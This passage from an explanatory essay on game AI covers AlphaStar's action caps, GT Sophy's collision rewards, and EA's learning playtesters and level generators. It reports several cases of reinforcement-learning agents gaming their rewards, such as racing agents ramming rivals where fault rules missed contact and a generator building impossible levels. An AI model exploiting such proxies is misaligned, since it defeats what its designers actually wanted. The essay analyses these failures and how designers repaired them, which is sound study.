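If another character could see one of these events or its aftermath, the game could report it to the player as news. Iassenev once followed a stalker through this whole cycle and was delighted, but the released game did not include it.

The studio replaced the dealers' quests with "smart terrains", places such as camps that attract characters and assign them tasks like sitting by the fire or sleeping. Iassenev regretted this simplification. He had wanted characters to have needs and choose how to meet them, and said that a place assigning someone the task of sleeping "is not the same thing". An innkeeper in Oblivion similarly eats lunch because his lunch package has become valid, not because he is hungry.

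Other behaviour disappeared because of an apparently unrelated decision. While his team was adding a planner, Iassenev watched two unarmed enemies run for some guns, discover they had no ammunition and race each other to find some. The loser panicked, and the winner came over to finish him off. This race can't happen in the final game because every character has unlimited ammunition.

Andrii Verpakhovskyi, a designer on the game, gave Eurogamer another reason for the cuts years later, as reported in VideoGamer's *Original Stalker A-Life was once so advanced that players were constantly outsmarted*. He said Iassenev (spelled Yasenev by VideoGamer) had built characters that were "smarter than an average human". They had the same sensory information as the player, yet kept winning fights and finishing quests first. Colleagues struggled to persuade Iassenev to "carve out some space for the player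 to have fun too", and the studio eventually toned the characters down.

Verpakhovskyi's account is firsthand and describes a specific disagreement within the team, but he gives no figures. Winning is also weak evidence of intelligence in a shooter, because a program that sees only what a person can see may still aim more accurately and react sooner. In his 2008 interview, Iassenev says that fights and teamwork still needed improvement and does not mention players losing too often, though he was describing a later version of the AI.

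In another account, characters finish the game before the player does. An unsourced reader comment under Johnson's exchange with other developers describes a 2005 version in which the screen suddenly went blank and the game ended because another stalker had completed the main quest. Iassenev confirms that the team planned to let other stalkers solve the Zone's mystery before the player, or at least gather part of the information, but he doesn't claim that this ever worked. Verpakhovskyi's remark about quests doesn't settle whether it did, because characters could finish quests without finishing the story.

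The plan risked letting a stalker solve the mystery before the player, even if none of them was especially clever. Suppose 50 stalkers are trying and each has a 1 percent chance of solving it first. If their chances are independent, the probability that none succeeds is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. In the other 39 percent of games, a stranger would solve the mystery first, probably without the player seeing it.

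In the released game, important characters stay in one place until their part of the story ends (Cicala, 2017, *A-Life*). The rest can wander, fight and die without blocking the plot. Bethesda protected the main story of Oblivion similarly by making some characters impossible to kill. Stalkers still compete with the player in a ranking based mostly on kills, which keeps a little of the original rivalry without letting it end the player's game.

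### AlphaStar and the limit on its actions

Speed is a bigger problem in StarCraft II, where two players build bases and armies in real time and professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute. A program isn't limited by how fast hands can move, so it could win through speed alone. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted its program to win by making better decisions, so it limited how many actions the program, AlphaStar, could take.

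AlphaStar learned first by imitating recorded human games and then by reinforcement learning against other versions of itself. In private matches in December 2018, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (known as TLO) and then Grzegorz Komincz (known as MaNa), by five games to none each. Wünsch was not playing the alien race he normally used. DeepMind showed the games publicly in January 2019, and on the same day Komincz won a live match against a newer version of AlphaStar.

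The version that lost the live match had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, one at a time, as human players do. The earlier versions, which won all ten of their games, could see every visible part of the map at once. But the losing version had also trained for only seven days, so we can't tell from one match how much the camera mattered.

In its announcement, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and that its delay between observing and acting averaged 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking.

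AlphaStar acted much faster in battle than on average. In one game against Komincz, it attacked from several directions with Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance. It kept pulling damaged Stalkers out of danger at the last moment while the healthy ones went on shooting. During such fights the game's own counter passed 1,000 actions a minute and at times reached about 1,500. People can reach high numbers too, but many of their actions are repeated clicks or come from holding down a key, which is partly why Wünsch's average was so high. AlphaStar's actions were precise, and nearly all of them were useful.

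A player could be superhumanly fast for the ten seconds that decide a match and still have an ordinary average. For example, a player who averages 280 actions a minute over ten minutes takes 2,800 actions. Ten seconds at 1,500 actions a minute uses 250 of them, which leaves 2,550 for the other 590 seconds, or about 259 a minute.

DeepMind had in fact limited shorter periods as well. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the project, listed the limits in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit:

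| Period | Highest rate allowed, per minute | Actions this allows in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

DeepMind took these values from statistics on human play, and the program ignored any actions beyond these limits. The game's counter could still show 1,500, partly because it may count one of AlphaStar's actions several times. AlphaStar could also use all 50 actions allowed in a five-second period within a single second.

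Winning was a good objective for a contest and AlphaStar stayed within its limits, so the problem was a missing constraint rather than a bug. DeepMind wanted to stop AlphaStar from controlling its army in ways no person could, and used the number of actions as a proxy. The limit was based on human players, who waste many of their clicks, so it gave an advantage to a program that wastes almost none.

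DeepMind tightened the rules for the version of AlphaStar that Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2019. It had to view the map through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. Wünsch, who was by then advising the project, approved the conditions. This version played anonymously on the game's public servers and reached Grandmaster, the top league, ranking above 99.8 percent of active players.

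The new limit cut the largest five-second burst from 50 actions to 22, a reduction of 56 percent. Over a whole minute it allowed 264 actions (22 × 12) instead of 300, a reduction of only 12 percent. DeepMind had therefore restricted short bursts, which were the subject of the complaint, much more than sustained speed. AlphaStar could still use its 22 actions in quick succession, and each could count as up to three on the game's counter. The limit also didn't make its clicks less accurate.

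The evidence for this case is unusually good because DeepMind published its rules and released recordings of the matches, so outsiders could watch the bursts. In 2019, AlphaStar was still better than nearly everyone under the stricter limits, so its strength did not depend entirely on the looser ones. The 2019 results do not show how the ten games against Wünsch and Komincz would have gone under the later rules.

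### Three repairs and what they cost

A studio with an opponent that plays too well can change its objective, make it play worse, or cap a particular ability.

When victory was never the real purpose, changing the objective addresses the cause. Johnson's attitudes did this for Civilization, and penalties for unfair driving did the same for a Gran Turismo racing agent. But someone has to decide what good behaviour is and turn it into rules, and experienced players learn those rules. Lantz mentions a rule in Civilization that made the AI land its fleet at the city with the fewest defenders. A player who knew this could leave one city thinly guarded and wait nearby with an army.

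Old World goes further by openly giving the human and the computer different rules. Rivals start with several cities, so the player can't wipe them out in the opening turns. Those rivals can win only through victory points, which everyone can see. Johnson chose this restriction because players hate being told they have lost to a cultural victory by some nation they hardly know. The design gives up the appearance that every nation is playing by the same rules, which some players value.

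Making the opponent play worse is usually the easiest fix. Tara Teich, an AI programmer in Johnson's exchange, preferred to build the strongest opponent she could, then weaken it on the easier levels and give it extra help on the harder ones, which lets the same program serve beginners and experts. Alex Hutchinson, a creative director, wanted weaker behaviour in action games because, he argued, the player could never win in a fun way if enemies always took cover properly and escaped when flanked. He wanted a surprised enemy to show its shock and then let the player shoot it.

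Weakening an AI can remove the behaviour that made it interesting. Toning down S.T.A.L.K.E.R.'s characters gave the player more room, but the released game lacked the independent artifact hunters that Iassenev most enjoyed watching. A deliberately weakened AI can also bore people who have mastered the game, which is the second half of Chick's curve.

A cap leaves the objective and most of the skill intact, so it suits contests in which people want the opponent to play as well as it can. But its designers have to know which ability makes the contest unfair and over what period to measure it, because an optimiser will learn to use whatever the cap still allows. Training under a limit of 300 actions a minute doesn't teach a program to spread them evenly if using them in bursts wins more battles.

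Caps are at least easy to check, because anyone with a recording of a StarCraft II match can count the actions in each five-second period and compare them with the limit. Johnson couldn't measure whether a rival had betrayed the player too soon, so he had to rely on how people felt about losing.

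## Gran Turismo: a racing agent that found gaps in its collision rules

In motor racing, as with Johnson's computer-run nations, people recognise unfair play when they see it but can't measure it exactly. Sony AI, a research laboratory, faced this problem when training GT Sophy, an agent that races in Polyphony Digital's realistic PlayStation driving game, Gran Turismo. Sony wanted the agent to beat the world's best players without barging them off the road. Early versions either backed away from other cars or found ways to ram them without losing points.

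Few cases in game AI are as well documented as this one. Peter Wurman and colleagues described the finished agent in Nature in February 2022, and the journal's *Peer Review File* contains the referees' objections and the team's answers. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the versions that failed.

### How GT Sophy learned to race

GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning, without recordings of human drivers. It could adjust its steering, throttle and brakes only ten times a second, a limit similar in purpose to AlphaStar's cap on actions. Gran Turismo runs only in real time, so training each agent for the October 2021 event took 20 consoles 12 days.

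The agents practised a mixture of situations and could lose a skill if too little of the recent training data involved it. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car*, the team therefore stored the data for each skill separately and sampled from each store in fixed proportions.

The reward function had to cover both speed and manners. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, published one for a later agent that drives from camera images. Its terms and weights follow the Nature paper and an intermediate agent that drove alone. At each step, the program multiplies each quantity below by its weight and adds the results:

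| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the centre line | +1 |
| Overtaking | Distance gained on each nearby car | +3 |
| Shortcut | Time with at least three tyres off the track × speed | −10 |
| Barrier | Time touching a barrier × speed | −20 |
| Collision speed | Square of the difference in speed between the two cars | −0.5 |
| Any contact | 1 if the car is touching another | −6 |
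| Steering change | Size of the change in steering angle | −0.5 |
| Steering history | A measure of rapid left-right reversals | −5 |

The progress term rules out the CoastRunners boat's trick. A car that drives in a circle loses as much distance on the way back as it gained on the way out, so it gets no net progress reward. Dropping behind a rival to overtake it again also brings no net reward, for the same reason that Alma gains nothing by getting hungry when increases in hunger count against her.

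Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the shortcut penalty is 10 points for each metre driven off the track, assuming the units are metres and seconds. Cutting 20 metres across the grass loses the agent 200 points, as many as it would earn for 200 metres of progress. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), which describes the solo agent, explains that the barrier penalty is meant to stop the car from using walls to change direction quickly. It doesn't record whether an agent had tried this.

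### Why nobody could write the etiquette down

In organised races, referees called stewards watch the driving and decide who deserves a penalty. A driver may be unable to avoid hitting a rival who brakes a fraction of a second earlier than expected. Drivers are allowed to defend a position, but not so hard that passing becomes impossible. Alisa Devlic, one of the Sony researchers, says in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from, and that judges decide penalties subjectively, in context, after watching replays.

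One of Nature's referees thought the discussion of etiquette meant only that certain collisions were forbidden, and suggested cutting those paragraphs. The team replied that some collisions are acceptable, depending on the context.

A later experiment supports the team. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of agents to ten people familiar with the game and asked which better met the goal of winning while obeying the rules and being a good sport. The judges agreed with one another about 79 percent of the time. Some of their disagreement may have been about speed rather than etiquette, but the result suggests that no single formula would satisfy them all.

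GT Sophy could detect that it had touched another car, but not whether it was to blame. Sony AI had too few collisions that people had already judged to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to assign blame.

Stewards couldn't have judged the training races either, because of the 240 days of console time and because their penalties would have come too late. Reinforcement learning usually counts a later reward for less than an immediate one, and the baseline GT Sophy multiplied future reward by 0.9896 for each step of a tenth of a second. A penalty ten seconds after a collision would count for about 35 percent of its value (0.9896^100), and one a minute after it for about 0.2 percent. The team therefore needed a rule that a program could apply at the moment of contact.

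### From timid to aggressive

The first rule penalised the agent for any collision, including those that other drivers caused, so keeping its distance helped protect its score. In early tests against some of the best racers at Polyphony, it braked when other cars passed and gave way when they came near. Rivals who discovered this could have bullied it out of the way.

To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. Against human racers or the game's built-in AI, it avoided collisions by pulling over to the side of the road, waiting for everyone to pass and then driving round alone.

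This was a specification failure, because the designers wanted to discourage causing collisions and had used being in one as a proxy.

Next, the team wrote rules by hand to decide who was at fault, based on the limited data and on conversations with esports stewards. They tried several sets of rules, and every one eventually produced an agent that could hit opponents without a penalty.

Sony AI doesn't list the rules or the exact loopholes, but an invented rule shows how a loophole might arise. Suppose the program always blames the car behind. An agent could then swerve in front of a faster rival and brake, so that the rival hits it from behind, loses time and is blamed. A steward would see the swerve, but the program would miss it because it checks only which car was in front. Adding a check for swerving would help until the agent learned a manoeuvre just outside the definition of a swerve.

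Just over a week before the first public event in July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against expert drivers at Polyphony. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked cars that tried to pass. The drivers warned that stewards would throw such agents out of the real event.

The 2026 retrospective says these agents crashed into opponents "on purpose", which is a stronger claim than the evidence requires. Training favoured contact because it gained ground and the fault rules often missed it. This was specification gaming whether or not the agents had any idea of harming a rival.

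The test with expert drivers mattered because the agent's score could not have exposed the fault, since the reward did not distinguish an unpunished collision from no collision. According to its reply to the peer reviewers, the team had other measures that gave a rough indication of sportsmanship, but it also relied on the impressions of very good drivers.

### Three penalties in place of one

In the remaining week, the team changed the reward, trained a new batch of agents and tested them to select the best. The new collision penalty was the sum of up to three parts:

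- a small penalty for any contact, whoever caused it;
- a rear-end penalty proportional to the square of the relative speed;
- on the Circuit de la Sarthe track only, an unsporting-collision penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as rear-ending a car, sideswiping one on a straight or colliding in the middle of a turn.

Squaring the speed makes the penalty far larger for hard hits than for gentle ones. If the agent runs into the back of a car at a relative speed of 10 metres a second, the rear-end penalty is 25 times as large as at 2 metres a second, because the squares of the speeds are 100 and 4.

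But squaring also makes a gentle shove almost free. With the 2025 weights, which apply the squared term to any collision between cars, contact at half a metre a second costs 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 points. An agent could lean on a rival at nearly the same speed and push it off the road for next to nothing. The fixed penalty of 6 closes that gap:

| Relative speed (metres per second) | Speed penalty | Fixed penalty | Total |
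|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 6 | 6.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 6 | 56 |

The fixed part works because it doesn't try to judge fault, so the agent can't exploit a wrong judgement. It is unfair to an agent that someone else hits, so the team kept it small and left most of the punishment to the other parts. Fault rules are still used alongside the fixed part. The reward terms that Ma and colleagues list for their baseline GT Sophy include both a complex penalty that tries to determine fault and a constant one for any contact.

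Under these weights, the agent could still gain points overall by hitting a car if the hit opened up an otherwise impossible pass. The overtaking term in Lee and colleagues' reward applies from 40 metres behind a car to 20 metres ahead of it, so a complete pass earns 3 × 60 = 180 points, while a brief hit at 10 metres a second deducts 56. A clean pass earns the full 180, so training favours clean passes wherever the agent is skilful enough to make them.

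### Why the same penalty no longer made the agent pull over

The first version had also penalised any contact, which made the agent too timid to race. According to Sony AI, the penalty hurt the agent's racing less the second time because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and had practised against better opponents.

Suppose a pass earns 10 points and a collision loses 50. A clumsy driver who collides in 30 percent of passing attempts loses an average of 15 points per attempt to collisions, and does better by staying back. A driver who collides in 4 percent loses an average of only 2, and should try to pass. The same reward can therefore produce timid or confident driving, depending on the driver's skill.

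Some of the agent's extra skill came from better information about other cars. At first the agent sensed them through up to two dozen imaginary rays, each returning the distance to the nearest car in its path. The agent could miss a car between two rays, and it couldn't tell from a distance alone whether a car was slowing down. The team then tried a grid of cells around the agent, but a small movement across a cell boundary could change the agent's predictions abruptly.

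The final version used two lists, one of up to seven cars within 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and one of up to seven cars within 20 metres behind. This reduced the blind spots, so the agent could safely drive closer to other cars.

### Two races against the champions

GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in July 2021 and lost by 70 points to 86. It won two of the three races but did badly in the last, at Sarthe. Its cars received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. No agent was disqualified, but these counts are too small to show whether the agents were less careful than the humans.

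Sony's accounts differ on whether the agent was still timid after these improvements. The 2022 article says that the engineers didn't see it avoiding opponents. But the team's earlier reply to Nature's referees described the July agent as timid around other cars. At Sarthe, it once slowed down and moved over to let a driver called Yamanaka pass. The reply is more convincing because it identifies a specific incident. Apparently the week of repairs had stopped the worst aggression but hadn't fully removed the timidity.

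The July agent also started races poorly and couldn't use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead. The team had 111 days before a rematch with the same tracks, cars and drivers. They adjusted the practice situations to address these weaknesses and used a larger neural network. In October GT Sophy took the first two places in every race and won by 104 points to 52.

The agent still made some bad decisions after the improvement. The team told the referees that it sometimes tried to pass at the final chicane at Sarthe, a tight sequence of bends, and got a penalty for it. The engineers had tried very hard to discourage this, and the agent was skilled enough to pass later in the race.

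### How practice opponents changed the agent's manners

Sony also tested how much the agent's behaviour depended on the cars it practised against. The researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four at Sarthe against the October version of GT Sophy. They recorded the agents' team scores and how many collisions the agents had probably caused.

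| Practice opponents | Result against the October agent |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in AI only | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Trained agents prone to causing accidents | Avoided other cars and raced uncompetitively |
| The built-in AI and well-behaved trained agents | Best scores and fewest unsporting collisions |

The built-in drivers' behaviour didn't vary enough to prepare an agent for other opponents. Agents that practised against the accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars rather than drive aggressively themselves, because being near another car usually led to a collision whatever they did. Sony AI compares this to "learned helplessness", a term from psychology for giving up after repeated harm that one can't prevent.

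Aggressive opponents can thus make an agent timid even if nobody raises its collision penalty. In the earlier arithmetic, they raise the chance of a collision from 4 percent back toward 30. A designer who examined only the reward function would miss this cause.

Five agents per group is a small sample, though each took days to train. The test also favoured the third group, because its agents had practised against the same mix of opponents as the October agent they then raced. The groups might have ranked differently against reckless human drivers. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of practice opponents matters, but weaker evidence that this mix is best. Sony continued to choose the practice opponents by hand.

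### From champions to ordinary players

Polyphony and Sony AI released GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, at first on four circuits. That November, it became a permanent part of the game, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players choose and tune the agent's cars in custom races. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of the Power Pack, a $29.99 add-on.

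With the release, giving players a good race became more important than winning. In 2021 the agent had to beat four champions, but Wurman describes the aim of version 2.1 as a race that is achievable and fun for beginners as well as advanced players. Sony says it also trained that version for greater sportsmanship, finesse and temperament.

Sony AI's retrospective gives no infraction counts or player ratings for the released versions, so the 2021 events remain the better evidence about collisions. They may be a poor guide to how the agent races against ordinary players at home. Champions rarely ram another car, but a beginner might do it often, by accident or for fun. The opponent experiment suggests that an agent needs practice with a wide range of drivers to handle such players, and that too many reckless drivers in training could make it drive too cautiously again.

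In later research, the standard for acceptable contact was still partly a human choice. Lee and colleagues compared their camera-driven agent with Mikail Hizal, a former world champion, in races against 19 built-in drivers. From the saved versions of the agent with less contact time than the worst they had observed from Hizal, they chose the one that won by the most. If a little contact helps a car win, this method tends to favour versions near the limit. At Sarthe, the selected agent beat most of Hizal's results but spent more time touching other cars than he did. Lee and colleagues attribute the extra contact to randomness at the first corner, where most of the collisions happened.

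### Asking a language model to write the reward

Years of trial and error went into GT Sophy's reward function. Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the work from one sentence, which asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Their method had four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions as computer code.
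2. A filter keeps the five that best match earlier judgements about which agents drove well.
3. The system trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system keeps the best one.
5. A person watches that agent and describes its faults, and GPT-4o uses the comments to revise the reward.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times. They also ran a simpler version that wrote one reward function per round, and a version in which a language model supplied the comments instead of the person. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

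| Method | Valid agents | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reward functions per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten reward functions per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference between ten valid agents and eight could easily be chance, but the difference between ten and three is much harder to explain by chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that wide would occur about three times in a thousand by Fisher's exact test. Human comments therefore seem to have mattered more than the number of reward functions. The person commenting had to notice what was wrong with the driving but didn't have to write code.

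The 2026 retrospective concludes that the most demanding step in applying reinforcement learning to a new area can be automated where people can specify the objective in language. Seven of the ten agents were invalid, which is a reason to be more cautious about this conclusion for sportsmanship. However, both models are now old, and a newer one might need less help.

Contact time and time off the track are only proxies for fair driving. The researchers added time off the track after seeing some agents gain an advantage from illegal shortcuts. Neither measure accounts for fault, so a blameless driver in a long collision scores worse than a driver who causes a short one. The researchers also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance. This reduces the influence of luck, but it could discard the rare races in which an agent drove worst.

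In a smaller experiment, the researchers adjusted the weights of two poor reward functions until their scores on sample drives almost perfectly matched those of a good one. A designer who had checked only the scores would probably have approved the new weights. When the researchers trained new agents with the adjusted functions, one of the two produced better finishing places but more collisions. The sample drives came from other agents, so a close match on them couldn't guarantee a match on what the new agents learned to do.

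### Did the agent learn etiquette?

Wurman has called GT Sophy the first real AI "that we could call a good sport". In one October race, an agent tried to pass on the outside, pulled back to avoid a possible collision and later made a clean pass. A considerate driver would do that, but so would one who cared only about avoiding the penalty for contact.

Sony AI published an interactive chart that partly shows why the agent acts as it does. For a moment from that event, it displays how much future reward the agent expects from each combination of steering and speed. If the user moves the agent's car closer to a rival on a straight, driving straight ahead still has the highest expected reward, but the expected reward for steering into the other car drops sharply. The agent therefore doesn't simply keep away from other cars. The chart can't show whether the agent is concerned for the rival,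 because it only shows estimates of the agent's own reward.

Human judgement also accounts for some of the good behaviour. The agent gained and lost skills during training, so the last version was usually not the best, and the team narrowed thousands of versions down to one for the event. A referee for Nature objected that people had guided almost every part of the project, including the reward, the opponents and the choice of the final agent. The team answered that this was necessary because nobody had specified sportsmanship precisely. If so, much of the knowledge of etiquette was in the people who chose the agent, which only had to drive in a way they approved of.

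The evidence fits penalty avoidance better than a general understanding of fair play. Human drivers also avoid penalties, but they can usually apply the reason for a rule to situations the rule doesn't mention. Researchers can test whether the agent does the same.

Blocking would be a good test of whether the agent learned more than to avoid penalties. All three parts of the 2021 collision penalty required contact, so an agent that swerved across a rival's path and forced it to brake lost nothing if the cars didn't touch. It could even gain, because it lost points when an opponent passed it. The penalties discouraged blocking only to the extent that it risked a collision. Researchers could race the agent against cautious drivers who always brake in time, and ask stewards to judge the recordings without knowing which car the program was driving. The agent would have learned something beyond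 the penalties if it still left its rivals room, but not if it cut them off whenever it could do so without contact.

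## Automated playtesters and level generators: programs that look for exploits

Sony AI treated the gaps in GT Sophy's collision rules as faults to remove. Other developers train agents to look for such gaps before release, so that the studio can close them before players find them. Human playtests remain the best way to learn how a game feels, as Halo's surveys showed, and it took expert drivers to recognise GT Sophy's aggression. But people can't try every wall, jump and quest in a large game, and a studio that changes its game daily would have to ask them to start again each day.

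### An agent that walks through walls

Scripted testers usually follow a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces prepared in advance, so they go only where the designers expect players to go. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes tests at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) with learning agents that had a player's controls and no mesh. An agent earned a small reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away.

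The researchers removed the collision data from one wall of a small test map, which left the wall visible but not solid. The scripted agent kept to the ordinary route, but the learning agent quickly found it could walk through the wall and did so because that was the shorter way to its goal. On a similar map with five places where a character would get stuck, the researchers located all five by marking where the agents ran out of time.

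The same tendency kept the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon. The agent's reward doesn't distinguish a hole in a wall from a door, which is a drawback in an opponent but useful in a tester.

The system took about 30,000 actions a second on five computers. Bergdahl and colleagues equate this to 3,000 human players, assuming that a person takes 10 actions a second. But this is only a count of actions, and most of a learner's actions are clumsy. On the easiest of three maps, the agents needed 88 million frames of practice to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward. That is 17 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, while a person could probably learn the same thing in minutes.

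The agents also tested less of the map as training went on. They spread out over all of it at first but rarely left the best route once they had learned it, so they would probably miss any fault elsewhere that they hadn't found early in training.

### Rewarding an agent for reaching new places

EA's next system addressed this by dropping the goal. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded agents only for novelty, which researchers call curiosity. The program keeps a list of places the agents have visited. If an agent is more than 5 metres from every place on the list, its position becomes a new entry. Otherwise, the program adds one visit to the nearest entry. The reward is

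0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits to that place. The first visit earns 0.499, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing, so an agent has to keep moving on to keep collecting reward. Each attempt lasts one minute of game time, and later attempts usually start from places that few agents have visited.

The test map was 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with lifts, climbable walls and long sequences of jumps. In about 24 hours, 320 agents sharing one learned model covered 90 percent of it. Agents that acted at random reached only the easy areas, even though they also restarted from rarely visited places. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues later found, in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (2025), that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than a single one, in less time.

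High coverage produces far more data than anyone can review, so the EA system helps designers choose what to look at. Before training, a designer draws a boundary around the playable area and can mark regions that players should not be able to enter. The program saves an agent's path only if it crosses the boundary or enters a marked region at a point well away from earlier crossings. It also counts how many attempts end at each location, because an unusually high count suggests that characters get stuck there.

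The designers had planted some faults, including a missing collision box, and the agents found several more that they had not planted. In one, a character became wedged between two objects until the physics engine threw it into the sky. In another, the slope of a wall at one corner let agents climb to a platform that players were supposed to reach by lift. After the designers changed the slope, the only route left was by lift.

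A person still had to interpret these results. The map contained a pit meant to trap anyone who fell in, and a gap between two platforms that trapped characters by mistake. Both appear in the data as places where many attempts end, so only someone who knows the pit's purpose can tell which one needs fixing.

The reward also limits the search, because it counts a situation as new only if the agent's position is new. An agent gets no extra reward for trying an odd combination of items in a familiar room, so the agents could visit every metre of the map and still miss a fault that depends on that combination.

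### Testing whether a game is balanced

An automated playtester needs to play like a customer to judge whether a game is too hard, but not to find a hole in a wall. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an agent's skill, or how efficiently it completes its task, from its style, or how it plays. An agent with superhuman reactions can be very skilful and still play in a way no person would.

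Such an agent could mislead designers. Suppose a weapon is hard to aim, but the agent never misses and wins most of its matches with it. The designers might then weaken a weapon that ordinary players already found useless. None of the four EA case studies in *Winning Isn't Everything* reports designers misjudging a game's balance this way, though they do show other problems and some successes.

In a team sports game with two players on each side, an agent earned 1 point for a goal and 0.8 for gaining the ball, and lost the same amounts when its team conceded or it lost the ball. One version learned to take the ball and wander in its own half, where the scripted opponents never chased it, until time ran out. Ignoring the chance of winning the ball back, if a shot always gives the ball away, shooting loses 0.8 points and earns 1 only when it scores, so it raises the expected reward only if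 more than four shots in five go in. Zhao and colleagues blame the learning algorithm for settling on a poor strategy, and a different algorithm did learn useful teamwork from the same reward. A designer who saw only the final scores might have concluded that the game produced too many goalless draws, when the fault was in the opponents' script.

The second case was a mobile game about gathering resources and upgrading buildings. The agent lost a point whenever it tried something the game didn't allow, such as an upgrade it didn't have the resources for, yet it sometimes kept trying the same forbidden action. This made the designers wonder whether people had the same trouble telling which actions were available. They had to ask more human players to confirm that the problem wasn't simply a weakness of the agent, and they then decided that the game needed clearer visual cues.

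*Exploring Gameplay With AI Agents* (de Mesentier Silva, Borovikov and colleagues, 2018) examined game balance in The Sims Mobile, where characters pursue careers that should be about equally hard to complete. The researchers rebuilt the game's basic rules as a separate program, so an agent could play in minutes what would take testers days. Thousands of simulated games revealed unbalanced actions and rewards that made no difference, and the designers changed the game as a result.

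The agents in that study searched for efficient ways through a career, so their results show how long a career takes a player who plans well. The method also tests only the specification. Testing a copy of the rules can reveal that a career is too slow, but not an implementation bug like the one behind Elite Dangerous's hybrid weapons, because the copy doesn't contain the faulty code.

For another game, a shooter still in development, EA's researchers prioritised playing style. Designers demonstrated an aggressive, sneaky or exploratory way of playing for about five minutes, and agents imitated it. This method produces behaviour closer to that of real players but gives up the chance of finding surprising strategies.

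### Searching a game's code for new rules

A program can also search a game's rules for unexpected possibilities. *Mechanic Miner* (Cook, Colton and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that invents game mechanics, which are rules that let a player do something, such as jump. The system uses reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a running program inspect and change itself. It makes a candidate mechanic by changing something in the game's code, and a second program then tries to finish a level that was impossible before. An evolutionary search keeps the mechanics that make the level solvable and produces variations on them.

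Suppose the exit is on a ledge too high to reach. The search would keep a button that reverses gravity, because the player could fall upward to the exit, and drop one that doubles running speed, because it wouldn't help. But a button that moves the player straight to the exit would pass the test on every level and ruin the game. Solvability is only a proxy for a good mechanic, so a designer still has to choose among the results.

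According to one story about Mechanic Miner, a mechanic it found worked only because of a bug in Cook's code. This is plausible because the method checks only whether the player reaches the exit, so a faulty rule can pass as well as a clever one. But without Cook's own account of the bug, the story deserves little weight as evidence.

The choice of player affects what such a search finds. *Embedded Mechanics Generation* compares learning agents with fixed search methods such as A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. The learning agents led to more varied and human-like mechanics, while the fixed methods were more stable but less creative. A later system, which Cook describes in *Pixie*, works inside any project built with the game engine Unity. Designers mark parts of their code to tell the system where to search and what to aim for, so they can exclude mechanics they already know they don't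 want.

### A level generator trained against a solver

Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation*, trained two agents together at EA, one to build levels and one to play them. In their platform game, each level develops as follows:

1. The generator places a platform, choosing its size, height, direction and distance from the last one.
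2. The solver tries to jump to it. It gains reward for getting closer to the finish and loses reward for falling or running out of time.
3. If the solver succeeds, the generator places the next platform.
4. The generator earns reward for the solver's progress. A difficulty setting determines whether it also gains or loses when the solver fails.

A generator could make the solver fail simply by putting the first platform out of reach. It would lose the reward for progress, because the level would end almost at once, but that didn't by itself prevent impossible levels. When the researchers stopped the solver from learning, the generator settled on gaps too wide to jump, and the solver kept leaping into them.

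Once the solver could learn again, it stopped attempting impossible jumps, because each fall reduced its reward. The generator then got more reward from jumps that the solver would attempt but sometimes miss. At the hard settings, the generator also lost a little reward at every step, so it gained nothing when the solver stood at the edge and refused to jump. Trivial levels didn't help it at those settings either, because the solver seldom failed on them. At the easy settings, the generator was supposed to produce simple levels.

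In one test, the solver finished 97 percent of platform levels at the easiest setting and 69 percent at the hardest. Between those settings, the average gap grew from 6.7 to 7.5 metres, and the platforms shrank from about 6 metres across to 4.

The solver also became better at levels it had never seen:

| How the solver trained | Unseen platform levels solved |
|---|---|
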